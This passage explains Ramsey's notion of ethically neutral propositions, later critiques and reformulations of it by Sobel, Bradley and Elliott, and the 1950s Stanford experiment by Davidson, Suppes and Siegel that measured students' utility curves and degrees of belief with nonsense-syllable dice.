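Ramsey based his definition of neutrality on logical atomism, which he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. In this theory, every proposition is built from atomic propositions, each of which can be true or false whatever the others are. A list of the true ones describes a whole world. Ramsey called an atomic proposition ethically neutral for a person if that person values equally any two worlds that differ only in whether it is true. A more complex proposition is neutral if all its atomic propositions are neutral.

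The definition needs atomic propositions because ordinary facts rarely change one at a time. If a coin had landed tails instead of heads, onlookers would have seen and remembered something different, and it would be hard to say which of these changes were part of the coin's landing tails. An atomic proposition, by definition, can change in truth value while all other atomic propositions stay the same. Elliott observes that most philosophers today reject this part of Wittgenstein's view, which leaves the phrase "differ only in *p*" without a clear meaning. Ramsey thought he could restate his theory without atomism, but he did not work out how.

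The definition also has the odd result that two propositions can be true in exactly the same circumstances even though only one of them is neutral. Suppose that "the coin lands heads" is neutral for a football fan. Then "the coin lands heads, and either my team wins or it does not" is not neutral, because it contains a proposition that the fan cares about.

A separate difficulty is that, as Ramsey noted, a world in which the coin has landed heads cannot be the prize for tails. Asking the person to imagine receiving it anyway would mean offering a contradiction, in which the coin lands both heads and tails. Elliott shows that this does not help if all contradictions count as the same proposition, because they would then all have the same value. A splendid world with heads and a dreadful world with heads would be equally good prizes for tails.

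The prizes in the test therefore have to leave open whether *p* is true, which is also why *p* must be neutral. If the prize for heads includes the coin landing heads, its value already takes the coin into account, and the simpler formula holds however much the person cares about the coin. Ramsey relied on this when he measured belief in propositions that are not neutral. He could not rely on it in the swapping test, because there he paired the same prize with heads in one bet and tails in the other.

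Ramsey's first axiom says that there is at least one ethically neutral even-chance proposition, but he needed a stronger axiom. To avoid contradictory gambles, every outcome had to leave at least one such proposition open. Even to confirm that the difference in value between two equally good outcomes is zero, his definition requires a gamble that gives the same outcome on heads and on tails, so that outcome can't already include how the coin lands.

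### Could someone have bet on it?

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argued that almost nothing is neutral in Ramsey's sense. His example was whether Dan Quayle, the former US vice-president, has an even number of hairs on his head. Sobel did not care about this, but in some possible worlds he has bet money on it, and in those worlds he would care very much. Since a person could bet on anything, Sobel concluded that no atomic proposition is neutral for any of us.

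Elliott replies that Sobel compared the wrong worlds. A world where Sobel wins the bet and one where he loses it differ in both the number of hairs and the money he receives. Ramsey's definition compares worlds that differ in only one atomic fact, so Sobel receives the same payment, $100, in both, even though he ought to have lost the bet in one of them. If he cares only about the money, the two worlds are equally good.

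This answers Sobel for people who care only about what a bet pays, but some bettors also like to be right. Whether a bettor was right depends only on what they bet on and how it turned out, so a world in which Sobel won his bet about the hairs can differ from one in which he lost it only in the fact about the hairs. For someone who values being right for its own sake, a possible bet is therefore enough to make a proposition matter in some world, and Sobel's conclusion stands.

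### Neutrality without atoms

In *Ramsey and the Measurement of Belief*, Bradley (2001) defines neutrality without mentioning atoms. A proposition *p* is neutral for a person if, for every proposition *q* compatible with both *p* and its negation, the person finds *q* alone, *q* with *p* true, and *q* with *p* false equally good. Bradley gives a dust storm on Mars as an example of something that affects none of his concerns.

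He saw that conditional offers would cause trouble. If a person wants some outcome A, then the truth of *p* matters to the prospect of "A if *p*", because *p* would bring A about. He therefore required only that *p* make no difference to the value of other propositions, leaving conditional prospects out. Elliott found that this restriction is not enough. Let *p* be "the coin lands heads", and let *q* be "either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it does not and I get kicked in the shins". This is an ordinary proposition, compatible with heads and with tails. But if *q* is true, I receive $100,000 on heads and get kicked in the shins on tails, so the truth of *p* still matters. *q* is in effect a bet written with "or" instead of "if", and one can write a similar *q* for any proposition whose truth is an open question.

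Bradley conceded that perhaps no proposition is perfectly neutral, but thought that some are good approximations. Elliott answers that, on Bradley's definition, none is even approximately neutral, because countless propositions like *q* make a large difference. Bradley is surely right about the things people usually think about when they toss a coin, but his definition covers everything they could possibly compare.

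One repair is to consider only the outcomes that the investigator uses as prizes. Elliott accepts that this blocks the counterexample about money and shins, as long as nobody offers that proposition as a prize, but he still sees no good reason to believe that most people have a neutral proposition. Ramsey never said exactly which outcomes he meant, and a person could care about every coin toss without being irrational or failing to maximize expected utility. Several later theories, including that of Davidson and Suppes, also assume that people have a neutral proposition.

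A lack of ethically neutral propositions is a more serious problem if Ramsey's procedure is meant to define subjective probability than if it is only meant to measure it. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) points out that the procedure can be read either way. As a definition, it would imply that a person who cares slightly about every event has no degrees of belief, which is hard to accept. If it is only a way to measure them, the method would just not work on that person.

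An investigator who offers someone four sums of money also needs much less than general neutrality. The person only has to be indifferent to how the coin lands when receiving those sums, and the investigator can check by asking whether they would prefer heads or tails if they got £36 either way. Sobel suggested a condition of this kind, that for any four worlds there is an even-chance proposition that is neutral with respect to them. Elliott objects that Sobel's definition of relative neutrality still relies on atoms, but this investigator hardly needs a general definition. To Bradley, even the broader assumption seems modest compared with the one in Leonard Savage's more influential 1954 theory, that the value of every outcome is independent of the circumstances in which it occurs.

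The method also fails if everything is neutral. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, discusses an imaginary "Zen monk", introduced by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, who is indifferent between all outcomes. An investigator can't offer the monk better or worse prizes, but the monk presumably still believes some things more strongly than others. Elliott replies that a degree of belief is a state that typically affects choices in a certain way, and that the monk can be in that state even if it doesn't affect the monk's choices. This reply is close to Ramsey's point that arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it, and it would work equally well for a person who cares about everything.

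### Equally good prizes instead of the same prize

In 2017, Elliott proved several representation theorems that do not require neutral propositions. His main change was to use equally good prizes instead of the same prize twice.

The puppy and the kitten show how this works. The investigator looks for a prize that comes with harmless puppies and is exactly as good, for this person, as a puppy that may spread disease. Suppose that a harmless puppy that chews the furniture is worth 3. The kitten is worth 0 in either case. The investigator now offers two gambles:

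- the puppy if puppies spread disease, the kitten if they do not
- the kitten if puppies spread disease, the furniture-chewing puppy if they do not

The first option is worth ¾ × 3 = 2.25 and the second ¼ × 3 = 0.75. The person takes the first, and the investigator correctly infers that they think the disease is more likely than not. Only someone who gave the disease a probability of ½ would be indifferent.

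The algebra is the same as in Ramsey's test, because two of the prizes share one utility and the other two share another. But here each prize specifies whether *p* is true, so the test works however much the person cares about *p*. Elliott makes the same substitution when he compares gaps in value, and then constructs the scale much as Ramsey did.

In place of a neutral proposition, the theorems assume a large supply of equally good outcomes. For any two worlds, there must be an even-chance proposition and two substitute worlds, each exactly as good as the one it replaces, with the proposition true in one substitute and false in the other. It follows that every level of value contains at least two worlds that differ in whether some even-chance proposition is true. Elliott imagines a coin that somebody tossed long ago and far away. Nobody bet on it or paid attention, and it had no important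 consequences. A world in which it landed heads and an otherwise similar world in which it landed tails will seem equally good to most people. The same coin can still decide somebody's fortune in other worlds, so Sobel's imaginary bets are no longer a problem.

The assumption could still fail, because some world might be the only one at its level of value, and certain gaps would then have no defined size. Elliott expects such cases to be rare and thinks one could prove a weaker theorem that allowed for them. He also acknowledges that something like neutrality remains, because at some level of value there has to be a proposition that can be true or false without making things better or worse. The theorems thus need only events that sometimes do not matter, which are much easier to believe in than an event that never matters.

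The theorems give a utility scale and a single degree of belief, between 0 and 1, for each proposition, but they do not guarantee that these beliefs obey the laws of probability. Someone could satisfy all the axioms and still believe more strongly in rain with thunder than in rain. One extra condition rules this out, and another makes the degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, but the full addition law would require much more. Elliott counts the lack of a guarantee as an advantage, since ordinary people's beliefs probably break the laws. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure belief, but Ramsey also wanted to show that the laws of probability are the logic of partial belief, and these theorems do not help with that.

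Elliott's later book restates the result for a finite set of prizes and considers what happens when a person does not meet every condition. For example, if no sure prize is exactly as good as a gamble, the investigator can still find upper and lower limits for the person's degree of belief. Suppose that B, who values money by its square root, prefers £10 to a gamble that pays £36 if it rains and nothing otherwise, but prefers that gamble to £8. On a utility scale where nothing is 0 and £36 is 1, £8 is about 0.47 and £10 is about 0.53, so B's degree of belief in rain lies between those figures. Elliott complains that critics often write as if a method is uninformative when it doesn't give an exact number.

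Other philosophers have said little about the 2017 theorems. The Australian National University's record of Elliott's paper lists five citations, and Elliott has done the main later work on the theorems himself. He also raised the main practical difficulties. Nobody can describe a complete world or compare two of them. The main theorem also requires infinitely many comparisons, and the person's beliefs and desires are more likely to change the longer the investigator takes to make them. Elliott points out that such problems affect any measuring procedure based on a theorem of this kind, whether or not it uses neutral propositions.

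### Tying the weather to a coin

Jeffrey's objection that Ramsey's imaginary offers change the beliefs they are meant to measure applies even if the coin is perfectly neutral. Suppose it is July, and the gamble is "sun tomorrow if the coin lands heads, snow if it lands tails". The person believes in sun to degree 0.7 and in snow to a degree close to 0. Once they accepted that the gamble was in force, they would believe in each to degree ½. They would also have to reconsider what they knew about the weather, and might well wonder whether someone who could control it would leave the coin alone. Elliott thinks that Ramsey's similar complaint about ordinary bets has more force against his own method. This is plausible because the person would learn much less from a stranger's eagerness to bet on a horse than from a stranger's ability to make it snow in July.

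This problem is less serious for offers that the investigator could really carry out, because people already believe that someone might pay them £36 if a coin landed heads. But one of Ramsey's complaints about the betting method was that it was not general enough. He wanted to measure how much people value anything at all, including the weather, and an investigator who offers only money and goods gives up that aim.

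Bradley first considers a simpler reply than his own, that people need only choose as if the gambles would pay out. A person could compare "sun if Labour wins the next election, rain if it does not" with the reverse without believing that anyone could arrange either. But they would have to work out what they would prefer if such offers were reliable, so Bradley concludes that the investigator may as well ask which of the two they would prefer to be true.

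Bradley thinks that Ramsey could have accepted the introspection this involves, because he objected only to reading off the strength of a belief by looking inward. Ramsey relied on introspection himself when he argued that strong beliefs need not come with strong feelings, reporting that he could find no such feelings in himself. He also held that people who judge how strongly they believe something are really judging how they would act in hypothetical circumstances, and presumably they do this by introspection too.

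The concession still has drawbacks. A person who gives up £9 for a chance of £36 has a reason to choose carefully, but nothing depends on what they say they prefer about the weather after an election. They may not know what they would prefer, or may give the answer they think they ought to give. Asking them may also change their beliefs. Elliott suggests telling people not to change any relevant opinions, but says only that this may reduce the changes, as far as people can follow the instruction.

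On Bradley's reading, a gamble is a conditional possibility that the person might like to be true, such as sun if Labour wins and rain if it does not. Elliott notes that nothing in Ramsey's axioms ensures that the value of such a possibility is an average of the values of the worlds in which it holds, weighted by how likely the person thinks each world is. In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, Bradley (2006) later developed a theory of preferences for both factual and conditional possibilities, from which Ramsey's theory follows as a special case.

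If an investigator accepts people's reports of what they would prefer, it is also harder to justify rejecting their reports of what they think is more likely. Bradley remarks that Ramsey seems to have distrusted even people's judgments that they believe one thing more strongly than another, although these look much like judgments about what they would choose. If people can tell an investigator that heads and tails seem equally likely, the investigator can find an even chance without swapping any prizes. Elliott adds that, with enough consistent judgments of this kind, one could measure belief along de Finetti's lines and would have little use for Ramsey's method. Someone who accepts reports of what people would prefer but still wants to keep Ramsey's method has to argue that people know their preferences better than they know their comparative beliefs, which is a psychological question.

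Elliott distinguishes what a numerical degree of belief means from how to find out a person's beliefs. Jeffrey's objection concerns finding out beliefs, so it matters most to an experimenter who wants to observe choices instead of asking questions. Such an experimenter needs prizes that they can actually hand over and a chance event that their subjects have no feelings about, which is why the Stanford group had a die made with nonsense syllables on its faces.

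## How did Davidson, Suppes and Siegel turn the method into an experiment?

Ramsey imagined an investigator who could offer people any possible world, but Davidson, Suppes and Siegel had to work with small amounts of money, dice and a few hours of each student's time. They conceived their experiments in November 1953 and finished them in the first half of 1954. They published the results in a technical report in 1955 and a short book, *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach*, in 1957. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, the work grew out of a Stanford project on value and decision funded by the Ford Foundation and two military research offices. Davidson and Suppes had never run an experiment, so they brought in Siegel, who was finishing a doctorate in psychology on the measurement of authoritarianism.

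### Poker dice at Harvard

The Stanford group wanted to improve on the experiment that Mosteller and Nogee (1951) had reported in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*. According to Moscati, Mosteller and Nogee tested ten undergraduates and five Guardsmen, but one undergraduate chose so erratically that they could find no utility curve for him. Each subject received a dollar to gamble with at the start of a session. The experimenters showed a card with a hand of poker dice, such as 66431 (a pair of sixes). A subject who accepted the bet rolled five dice and won a prize of between 2.5¢ and $5.07 if the roll beat the hand, but otherwise lost 5¢.

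Mosteller and Nogee set the utility of refusing the bet at 0 and of losing 5¢ at −1. The prize that just makes a bet acceptable then has a utility equal to the odds against winning. For example, if a hand makes the subject lose twice as often as he wins, the prize must have a utility of 2 to make up for the losses. Seven hands gave seven sums of money for each subject, with utilities from 0.5 to 101. Mosteller and Nogee then used the resulting utility curves to predict choices about more complicated bets, in which a roll could beat two hands, only the weaker one, or neither. They thought the predictions were less accurate than they had hoped, but right in general direction.

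Davidson and colleagues criticized Mosteller and Nogee's design because it had no systematic check that the numbers formed an interval scale. Mosteller and Nogee had tested some predictions, but they did not say precisely which.

Subjects also nearly always chose between a gamble and not playing. A person's like or dislike of gambling distorts the measurement most in this kind of choice, because it affects only one of the options. In a choice between two gambles, it largely cancels out. The remaining complaint was that Mosteller and Nogee had to assume their subjects believed the stated odds.

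### A ladder of six sums

Ramsey's axioms could not be tested experimentally as they stood, because they require infinitely many halfway points. Davidson and Suppes objected that no one can compare infinitely many alternatives. Physicists also assume infinite sets, for instance when they treat time as continuous, but the accuracy of their measurements partly justifies this, whereas in 1956 it was still an open question whether anyone could measure utility at all.

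Davidson and Suppes therefore replaced Ramsey's repeated halving with a finite set of outcomes that are equally far apart in utility, like the rungs of a ladder. The version in the 1955 report uses a single even-chance event and has six axioms. In words:

1. The subject ranks all the sums of money, with no ties.
2. Swapping the two prizes of a gamble makes it neither better nor worse.
3. If one gamble is as good as another, the other is as good as the first.
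4. Two gambles that are each as good as some middle one are as good as each other.
5. If two gambles are equally good and one has the better prize when the event happens, the other has the better prize when it does not.
6. Every step from one sum to the next one down is the same size. The subject is indifferent between a gamble on the top of one step and the bottom of another, and a gamble on the two sums in between.

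The last axiom, equal spacing, differs in kind from the others. If an experimenter chose the sums 0¢, 10¢ and 50¢ for someone who values money in proportion to its amount, that person would violate the axiom only because the experimenter had picked the wrong sums. Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, distinguishes "rationality" axioms, which any reflective person should satisfy, from "structure" axioms, which limit the situations a theory covers. He places equal spacing among the structure axioms and admits that it is unrealistic in general, though manageable in the Stanford experiments. Money comes in small steps, so an experimenter can search for sums that fit, but it is much harder to find six holidays equally spaced in value.

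Preferences that satisfy the six axioms determine a utility scale except for its zero and unit. The version that Davidson and Suppes published in 1956 also bans choices between a gamble and a sure thing, so that a taste for gambling cannot interfere. The set must therefore contain at least five outcomes. With only four, the one informative comparison is between a gamble on the best and worst outcomes and a gamble on the middle two. Indifference between these gambles is consistent with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, since 0 + 3 = 1 + 2, but also with 0, 1, 5 and 6. A fifth outcome adds two more comparisons, which are enough to make the steps between successive utilities equal.

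The finite theory puts weaker conditions on subjective probability than Ramsey's theory does. The probabilities of an event and of its not happening must add up to 1, and rolling an even number cannot be less probable than rolling a two. But the addition law need not hold in general. A person could give each side of a four-sided die a probability of 0.2 of coming up and 0.8 of not coming up. Each pair adds up to 1, but the probabilities of the four sides add up to only 0.8.

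Davidson and colleagues gave up the full addition law partly because some experiments suggested that people were more likely to break it than the theory's other conditions. They also gave it up because a finite set of outcomes can reveal only a finite number of probabilities. With four equally spaced outcomes, a person's choices can reveal a belief of 1/4 in one event and 2/5 in another, but no choice could reveal the 13/20 that addition would require. The theory can therefore describe people whose beliefs break the laws of probability, as Elliott's later theorems can.

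### The four hypotheses

The experimenters took it for granted that their subjects preferred more money to less, and tested four further hypotheses:

- **H1:** There is an event for which the subject does not mind which of two sums comes with its happening and which with its not happening, whatever the sums.
- **H2:** Given any two different sums, there are four others that complete a set of six equally spaced in utility. The subject's choices agree with thirteen indifferences that follow from the spacing.
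- **H3:** Once an event and three of the four sums in a pair of gambles are fixed, no more than one value of the fourth sum makes the gambles equally good.
- **H4:** The subjective probability of an event comes out the same whichever sums the experimenter uses to measure it.

H1 is Ramsey's test for an even chance, H2 covers the scale of value, and H3 and H4 cover the measurement of belief. Davidson and colleagues applied the hypotheses to each person separately, so every subject was in effect a new experiment. They did not claim the hypotheses held for most people.

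### Finding an event that nobody cared about

The experimenters had trouble with H1 from the start. In pilot studies they tried a coin, an ordinary die with odd numbers against even, and a pair of coins that could match or differ. Each time, most subjects favoured one side. With a single coin, Moscati reports, they often preferred to have the win on heads. These subjects may have thought heads more likely or just liked winning on heads. Ramsey's test does not distinguish between these explanations, and in either case even a fair coin was useless for building a scale.

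Davidson, Suppes and Siegel used a specially made die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. Earlier psychological research had found that people associate almost nothing with these syllables, so the experimenters hoped that no one would favour either. Siegel's widow, the psychologist Alberta Engvall Siegel, later credited him with the idea, though Moscati found nothing to confirm or refute this. The experimenters also used two similar dice, one with WUH and XEQ and the other with QUG and QUJ. All three dice passed the test with every subject.

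No one can observe perfect indifference to a swap, so the experimenters made one side of each swap a cent better and checked whether the subject chose that side. In one offer, a bet on ZOJ won or lost 5¢, while a bet on ZEJ won 6¢ or lost 5¢, and the subject had to bet on ZEJ to pass. In another, the subject had to choose winning 13¢ on ZOJ and losing 3¢ on ZEJ over losing 4¢ on ZOJ and winning 13¢ on ZEJ. If the subject values money in proportion to its amount, the first choice implies a subjective probability for ZOJ of at most 11/21 (about 0.52), and the second implies one of at least 16/33 (about 0.48).

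The offers also varied the gap between the prizes, from a few cents to 28¢. A subject who slightly preferred winning on ZOJ, but thought it slightly less likely than ZEJ, might be indifferent to a swap at one gap. At a larger gap, that preference would be too small to make up for the lower probability, and the subject would no longer be indifferent. A very small bias could still go undetected because of the one-cent allowance.

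### Building the scale

The experimenters started with two fixed sums, a loss of 4¢ and a gain of 6¢, and gave them utilities of −1 and +1. They chose sums on either side of zero so that subjects would expect to roughly break even, and made the gain slightly larger than the loss to favour the subjects. They then found each of the other four sums by asking a question about the ZOJ die or a die like it.

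The table shows the questions and the answers of two imaginary subjects. One values money in proportion to its amount. The other gives each cent lost twice the weight of a cent gained. The two sums in each gamble are equally likely, and the experimenter varies the sum x until the subject finds the options equally good.

| Utility of x | Option with x | Other option | Linear subject | Subject who minds losses double |
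|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6¢ or x | −4¢ for certain | −14¢ | −11¢ |
| 3 | x or the sum at −3 | 6¢ or −4¢ | 16¢ | 20¢ |
| −5 | the sum at 3 or x | 6¢ or the sum at −3 | −24¢ | −18¢ |
| 5 | x or the sum at −5 | 6¢ or −4¢ | 26¢ | 34¢ |

For the linear subject, the two sums in one option must add up to the same total as the two in the other. A sure loss of 4¢ counts as −4¢ whichever way the die falls, so the first question gives 6 + x = −4 − 4, and x is −14. The next gives x − 14 = 6 − 4, so x is 16. The third gives 16 + x = 6 − 14, so x is −24, and the fourth gives x − 24 = 6 − 4, so x is 26. The six sums are −24¢, −14¢, −4¢, 6¢, 16¢ and 26¢, each 10¢ above the last.

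For the other subject, a loss of 4¢ counts as −8. The first question becomes 6 + u = −8 − 8, where u is the utility of the unknown sum and a gain of 1¢ has a utility of 1. So u is −22, a loss of 11¢. The steps of this subject's scale are equal in utility but not in cents.

### Bounds in place of indifference

Subjects had to choose one of the two options, so they could not report indifference. Mosteller and Nogee's criterion for indifference, accepting a bet half the time, would not have worked at Stanford, because subjects who saw the same pair of options again nearly always made the same choice. Davidson and colleagues attributed this consistency mainly to the simplicity of their gambles. They also noted that a cent was large compared with the stakes and that they gathered the data in about two hours, whereas Mosteller and Nogee had taken months.

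They looked instead for the point at which the subject switched. Suppose a subject takes the sure loss of 4¢ over a gamble on 6¢ or −11¢, but takes the gamble if the possible loss is 10¢. The sum with a utility of −3 then lies between −11¢ and −10¢. The experimenter had to use both bounds in the next question, which might give bounds of 11¢ and 12¢ for the sum with a utility of 3.

The report continues this example to the next sum down. To find its lower bound, the experimenter offered 12¢ or x against 6¢ or −11¢. The subject took the option with x when x was −16¢, refused it at −20¢ and −18¢, and took it again at −17¢, so the lower bound was −18¢. A similar series with 11¢ and −10¢ in place of 12¢ and −11¢ gave the upper bound. The uncertainty in earlier bounds carries over into each new pair, so the later sums are less exact.

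### How the scale could fail

Almost anybody's answers to these questions will produce six sums, so the sums by themselves are no evidence that the person has a utility scale. The evidence came from further questions whose answers the scale predicts. For the linear subject these are:

| Option without x | Option with x | Predicted x |
|---|---|---|
| 6¢ or −24¢ | −4¢ or x | −14¢ |
| 26¢ or −24¢ | 16¢ or x | −14¢ |
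| 26¢ or −14¢ | 16¢ or x | −4¢ |
| 26¢ or −4¢ | 16¢ or x | 6¢ |

The last two questions should lead the subject back to the sums the experimenters started with. Because the actual answers gave bounds rather than exact sums, the experimenters tested whether the new bounds enclosed the old ones, as they should if errors accumulate and the subject maximizes expected utility.

Someone could fail the first check if they value money linearly but will never risk losing more than 20¢ when the other option avoids it. Their answers to the first two questions of the chain are −14¢ and 16¢, as before. In the third, they refuse to go below −20¢, so the lowest sum comes out at −20¢ instead of −24¢. The first check then compares 6¢ or −20¢ with −4¢ or x. No loss in it exceeds their limit, so they switch at −10¢, although the scale predicts −14¢. No set of utilities can fit both the −20¢ and the −10¢ answers.

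A single failed check was enough to reject H2 for that subject. Davidson and colleagues stressed that a failure showed only that the whole pattern of answers was inconsistent, not which answer was at fault. In *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model* (1956), a follow-up that used gramophone records as prizes, Davidson and Suppes counted the possibility of such a failure as an advantage of the earlier design, since many psychological scaling methods produce numbers whatever the subject does. However, the checks became more lenient as they went on, because wide bounds enclose an earlier result more easily than narrow ones.

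The experimenters used four of the thirteen indifferences in H2 to find the sums and four to check them. They left the other five untested because each was between a gamble and a sure sum.

### Correcting for the sure loss

Only one such comparison remained in the chain, but it was the first question, and all the others depended on it. Suppose the linear subject enjoys gambling enough to value every gamble 1¢ more. This subject will accept a gamble between 6¢ and −16¢ in place of a sure loss of 4¢, so the first sum comes out 2¢ too low. The next two sums become 18¢ and −28¢, which are 2¢ too high and 4¢ too low.

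The first check reveals the mistake because it compares one gamble with another and gives −18¢ where the chain gave −16¢. The experimenter would then raise the first sum by a cent and repeat the questions. Starting from −15¢, the chain gives 17¢ and −26¢, and the check gives −16¢. Starting from −14¢, the chain gives 16¢ and −24¢, and the check gives −14¢, matching the starting sum, so the adjustment is complete.

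A third of the subjects needed a correction, and one cent was enough for all but one of them. Davidson and colleagues tentatively concluded that the pleasure of gambling mattered less than people had supposed, at least for small sums. Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1957) later tried to measure this pleasure directly in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*. The correction weakened the first check, because the experimenter could adjust the chain until the check succeeded. It did not weaken the other three checks, which came afterwards.

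### Gambling with wages

The subjects were nineteen male students who had applied through the university's employment service for dull work at a dollar an hour. They arrived expecting to staple papers. The experimenters told each one that a subject had cancelled and offered him the place. He would get his $2 for the two hours immediately, in poker chips, and gamble with them. He could keep anything he had left at the end, but if he lost it all he would have to staple for the rest of the time without pay. One student refused.

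This gave the students a reason to take small sums seriously, though the risk was smaller than it looked. The experimenters had promised the employment service, without telling the students, that no one would average less than $2 a session. They could keep the promise by adding offers that the student would win whatever happened.

The experimenter sat across a table from the student and read out the options, and the student could take as long as he liked over each. In the pilot studies, several wins or losses in a row had made subjects hopeful or gloomy enough to change their answers to the same offer. A change in the size of their stake had a similar effect. So the experimenters delayed the payoffs. At first the student rolled after every choice, to learn the game, and then after every three or four. Once the measurement of utility began, he made all his choices before rolling for any of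 them, though each choice was still binding. The experimenters said that only 25 or 30 choices remained. There were usually more than twice as many, but nobody seemed to notice.

The dice caused another problem. If the same syllable came up three times in a row, most subjects temporarily thought it less likely to come up again. Some were influenced merely by hearing one syllable repeatedly paired with attractive prizes. The experimenters therefore rotated the three dice and varied the winning syllable at random, so that no syllable could win twice in succession. The subjects soon ignored the syllables and looked only at the money, and the experimenter began announcing the events only just before the roll.

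The authors acknowledged that these precautions left a weakness. Each offer depended on earlier answers, so the experimenter had to calculate during the session and knew which choice would confirm the theory. Students could also notice that three sums stayed fixed while the fourth gradually rose or fell. The experimenters added occasional dummy offers to hide this pattern, but more thorough methods took too long. And since different students received different offers, some of the differences between their utility curves may have come from the offers themselves.

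### Measuring belief in one side of a die

To measure a subjective probability other than one half, the experimenters used a die with two rounded ends, so it could land on only four sides. The sides carried the syllables ZEJ, WUH, XEQ and VAF. The student could bet on one side, such as ZEJ, or on "the field", meaning any of the other three.

The instructions included a sample offer. A bet on ZEJ would win 18¢ if ZEJ came up and lose 4¢ if it did not. A bet on the field would win 6¢ if any other side came up and lose 12¢ on ZEJ. Suppose that a student who values money linearly is indifferent between these bets, and let *s* be his subjective probability of ZEJ. Then:

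18*s* − 4(1 − *s*) = −12*s* + 6(1 − *s*)

Collecting the terms gives 30*s* = 10(1 − *s*), so *s* = 1/4. Betting on ZEJ leaves him 30¢ better off if it comes up and 10¢ worse off if it does not, and these balance only if he thinks ZEJ is three times as likely not to come up as to come up. For a student with a different utility curve, the experimenters replaced the cents with his own utilities. When a sum fell between two measured points, they assumed the curve was a straight line between them.

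They measured each student's degree of belief, *s*, with three different sets of sums, again looking for the point at which he switched. For the student whose utility was linear in money, one comparison set a gamble paying 16¢ on the chosen side and x on the field against one paying −14¢ on the chosen side and 6¢ on the field. He would switch when x was a loss of 4¢ if his degree of belief in that side was 1/4, but at a loss of 1.5¢ if it was 1/5. The other two comparisons set a gamble against a sure sum. H4 required the three ranges for *s* to overlap.

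A taste for gambling could affect those last two comparisons. Suppose the linear student has a true belief of 1/4 and gets pleasure worth 1¢ from any gamble. If a gamble pays 26¢ on the chosen side and loses 14¢ on the field, he will give it up only for a sure loss of 3¢ or less, which makes his belief look like 0.275. If it loses 24¢ on the chosen side and pays 16¢ on the field, he will give it up only for a sure gain of at least 7¢, which makes his belief look like 0.225. Because the errors run in opposite directions, a strong liking for gambling would separate the ranges and H4 would fail. A liking worth only 1¢ could go unnoticed within the bounds.

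## What did the experiment find?

All nineteen students passed the test for an even chance, and fifteen of them then made choices that fitted a utility scale. The experimenters measured belief in a one-in-four event for seven of those fifteen and got consistent results for five. Ramsey's method therefore worked from beginning to end for five students and broke down for six, and the experimenters did not try the last step on the other eight.

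Leaving out some early answers helped produce the perfect score on the first test. Davidson and colleagues report that when a student was confused in his first few plays, as occasionally happened, the experimenter added a few offers and treated the earlier answers as practice. This is reasonable for someone learning an unfamiliar game, but it meant deciding what counted as practice after seeing the answers.

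Two of the four students whose choices fitted no scale did not want to gamble with their pay and would have preferred to staple papers. Davidson and colleagues later thought it was a mistake to have persuaded these two to take part. The other two were extremely tense and asked for advice. They commented on their own lack of system, so they seemed to know that they were choosing erratically.

The tense students' failures are easy to understand, because their erratic choices left nothing stable to measure. The reluctant students' failures are harder to explain, because a steady dislike of gambling should largely cancel out when both options are gambles. Perhaps they disliked some gambles more than others, like the imaginary student who would never risk losing more than 20¢ if he could avoid it.

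### Where Subject 1 switched

Davidson and colleagues use the student they call Subject 1 to show what a successful prediction looked like. They offered him two gambles on the nonsense-syllable die:

- lose 4¢ or win x
- win 6¢ or win 11¢

On his scale, 6¢ had a utility of 1 and 11¢ a utility of about 3, for a total of about 4. A loss of 4¢ had a utility of −1, so the options would be equally good if x had a utility of about 5. The experimenters had already found, from a different offer, that the amount with this utility lay between 14¢ and 18¢ for him, so he should have switched from the second option to the first somewhere in that range. A person who valued money in proportion to its amount would have switched at 21¢, because −4 + 21 = 6 + 11.

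Subject 1 switched options when x was between 14¢ and 18¢. At 18¢, the first option paid 7¢ on average and the second 8.5¢, so he gave up 1.5¢ for a chance at the largest prize. A general liking for gambling cannot explain this, since it would have made both options more attractive.

For all fifteen students, every tested prediction about choices between two gambles held within the limits of the method. A utility scale also described the choices more closely than expected money value did, but this is weaker evidence because the experimenters had fitted four of the scale's sums to each student's answers.

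### The common shape of the curves

For each of the fifteen students, the experimenters found ranges for four sums of money. Only twenty of the sixty ranges included the proportional figure, which is the sum for someone who values money in proportion to its amount. The table gives the proportional figures and five students' results.

| | Utility −5 | Utility −3 | Utility 3 | Utility 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
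| Proportional to money | −24¢ | −14¢ | 16¢ | 26¢ |
| Subject 1 | −18¢ to −15¢ | −11¢ to −10¢ | 11¢ to 12¢ | 14¢ to 18¢ |
| Subject 7 | −18¢ to −7¢ | −7¢ to −6¢ | 7¢ to 14¢ | 10¢ to 23¢ |
| Subject 8 | −25¢ to −21¢ | −14¢ to −13¢ | 14¢ to 17¢ | 23¢ to 28¢ |
| Subject 9 | −35¢ to −29¢ | −12¢ to −11¢ | 16¢ to 18¢ | 43¢ to 50¢ |
| Subject 10 | −26¢ to −20¢ | −15¢ to −14¢ | 14¢ to 15¢ | 20¢ to 27¢ |

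Only three of the fifteen students, including Subject 8, had results consistent with valuing money in proportion to its amount. According to Moscati, the 1957 book describes ten of the other twelve students' curves as having the same general shape as Subject 1's. An extra cent made more difference to these students when they were already winning or losing several cents than near zero.

This shape made them cautious about losses and willing to take risks for wins. Subject 1's results imply that he would choose a gamble that won 12¢ or lost 11¢ over one that won 6¢ or lost 4¢, although it paid half a cent less on average. They also imply that he would choose a gamble that lost either 4¢ or 10¢ over one that won 6¢ or lost 18¢, although this cost him an extra cent on average. Davidson and colleagues compared the pattern to a curve that Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had proposed in 1948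 in their work on gambling and insurance. Most of the students would have paid a little both to insure against a small loss and to have a chance of a small win.

Subjects 2 and 9, by contrast, would take risks with the largest loss but were cautious about the largest win. Subject 9 needed 43¢ to 50¢ to reach a utility of 5, while Subject 1 needed 14¢ to 18¢. The 1957 book describes the curves for Subjects 2 and 9 as the reverse of the other ten, but like most of the others, these two students would pay to avoid the smaller loss.

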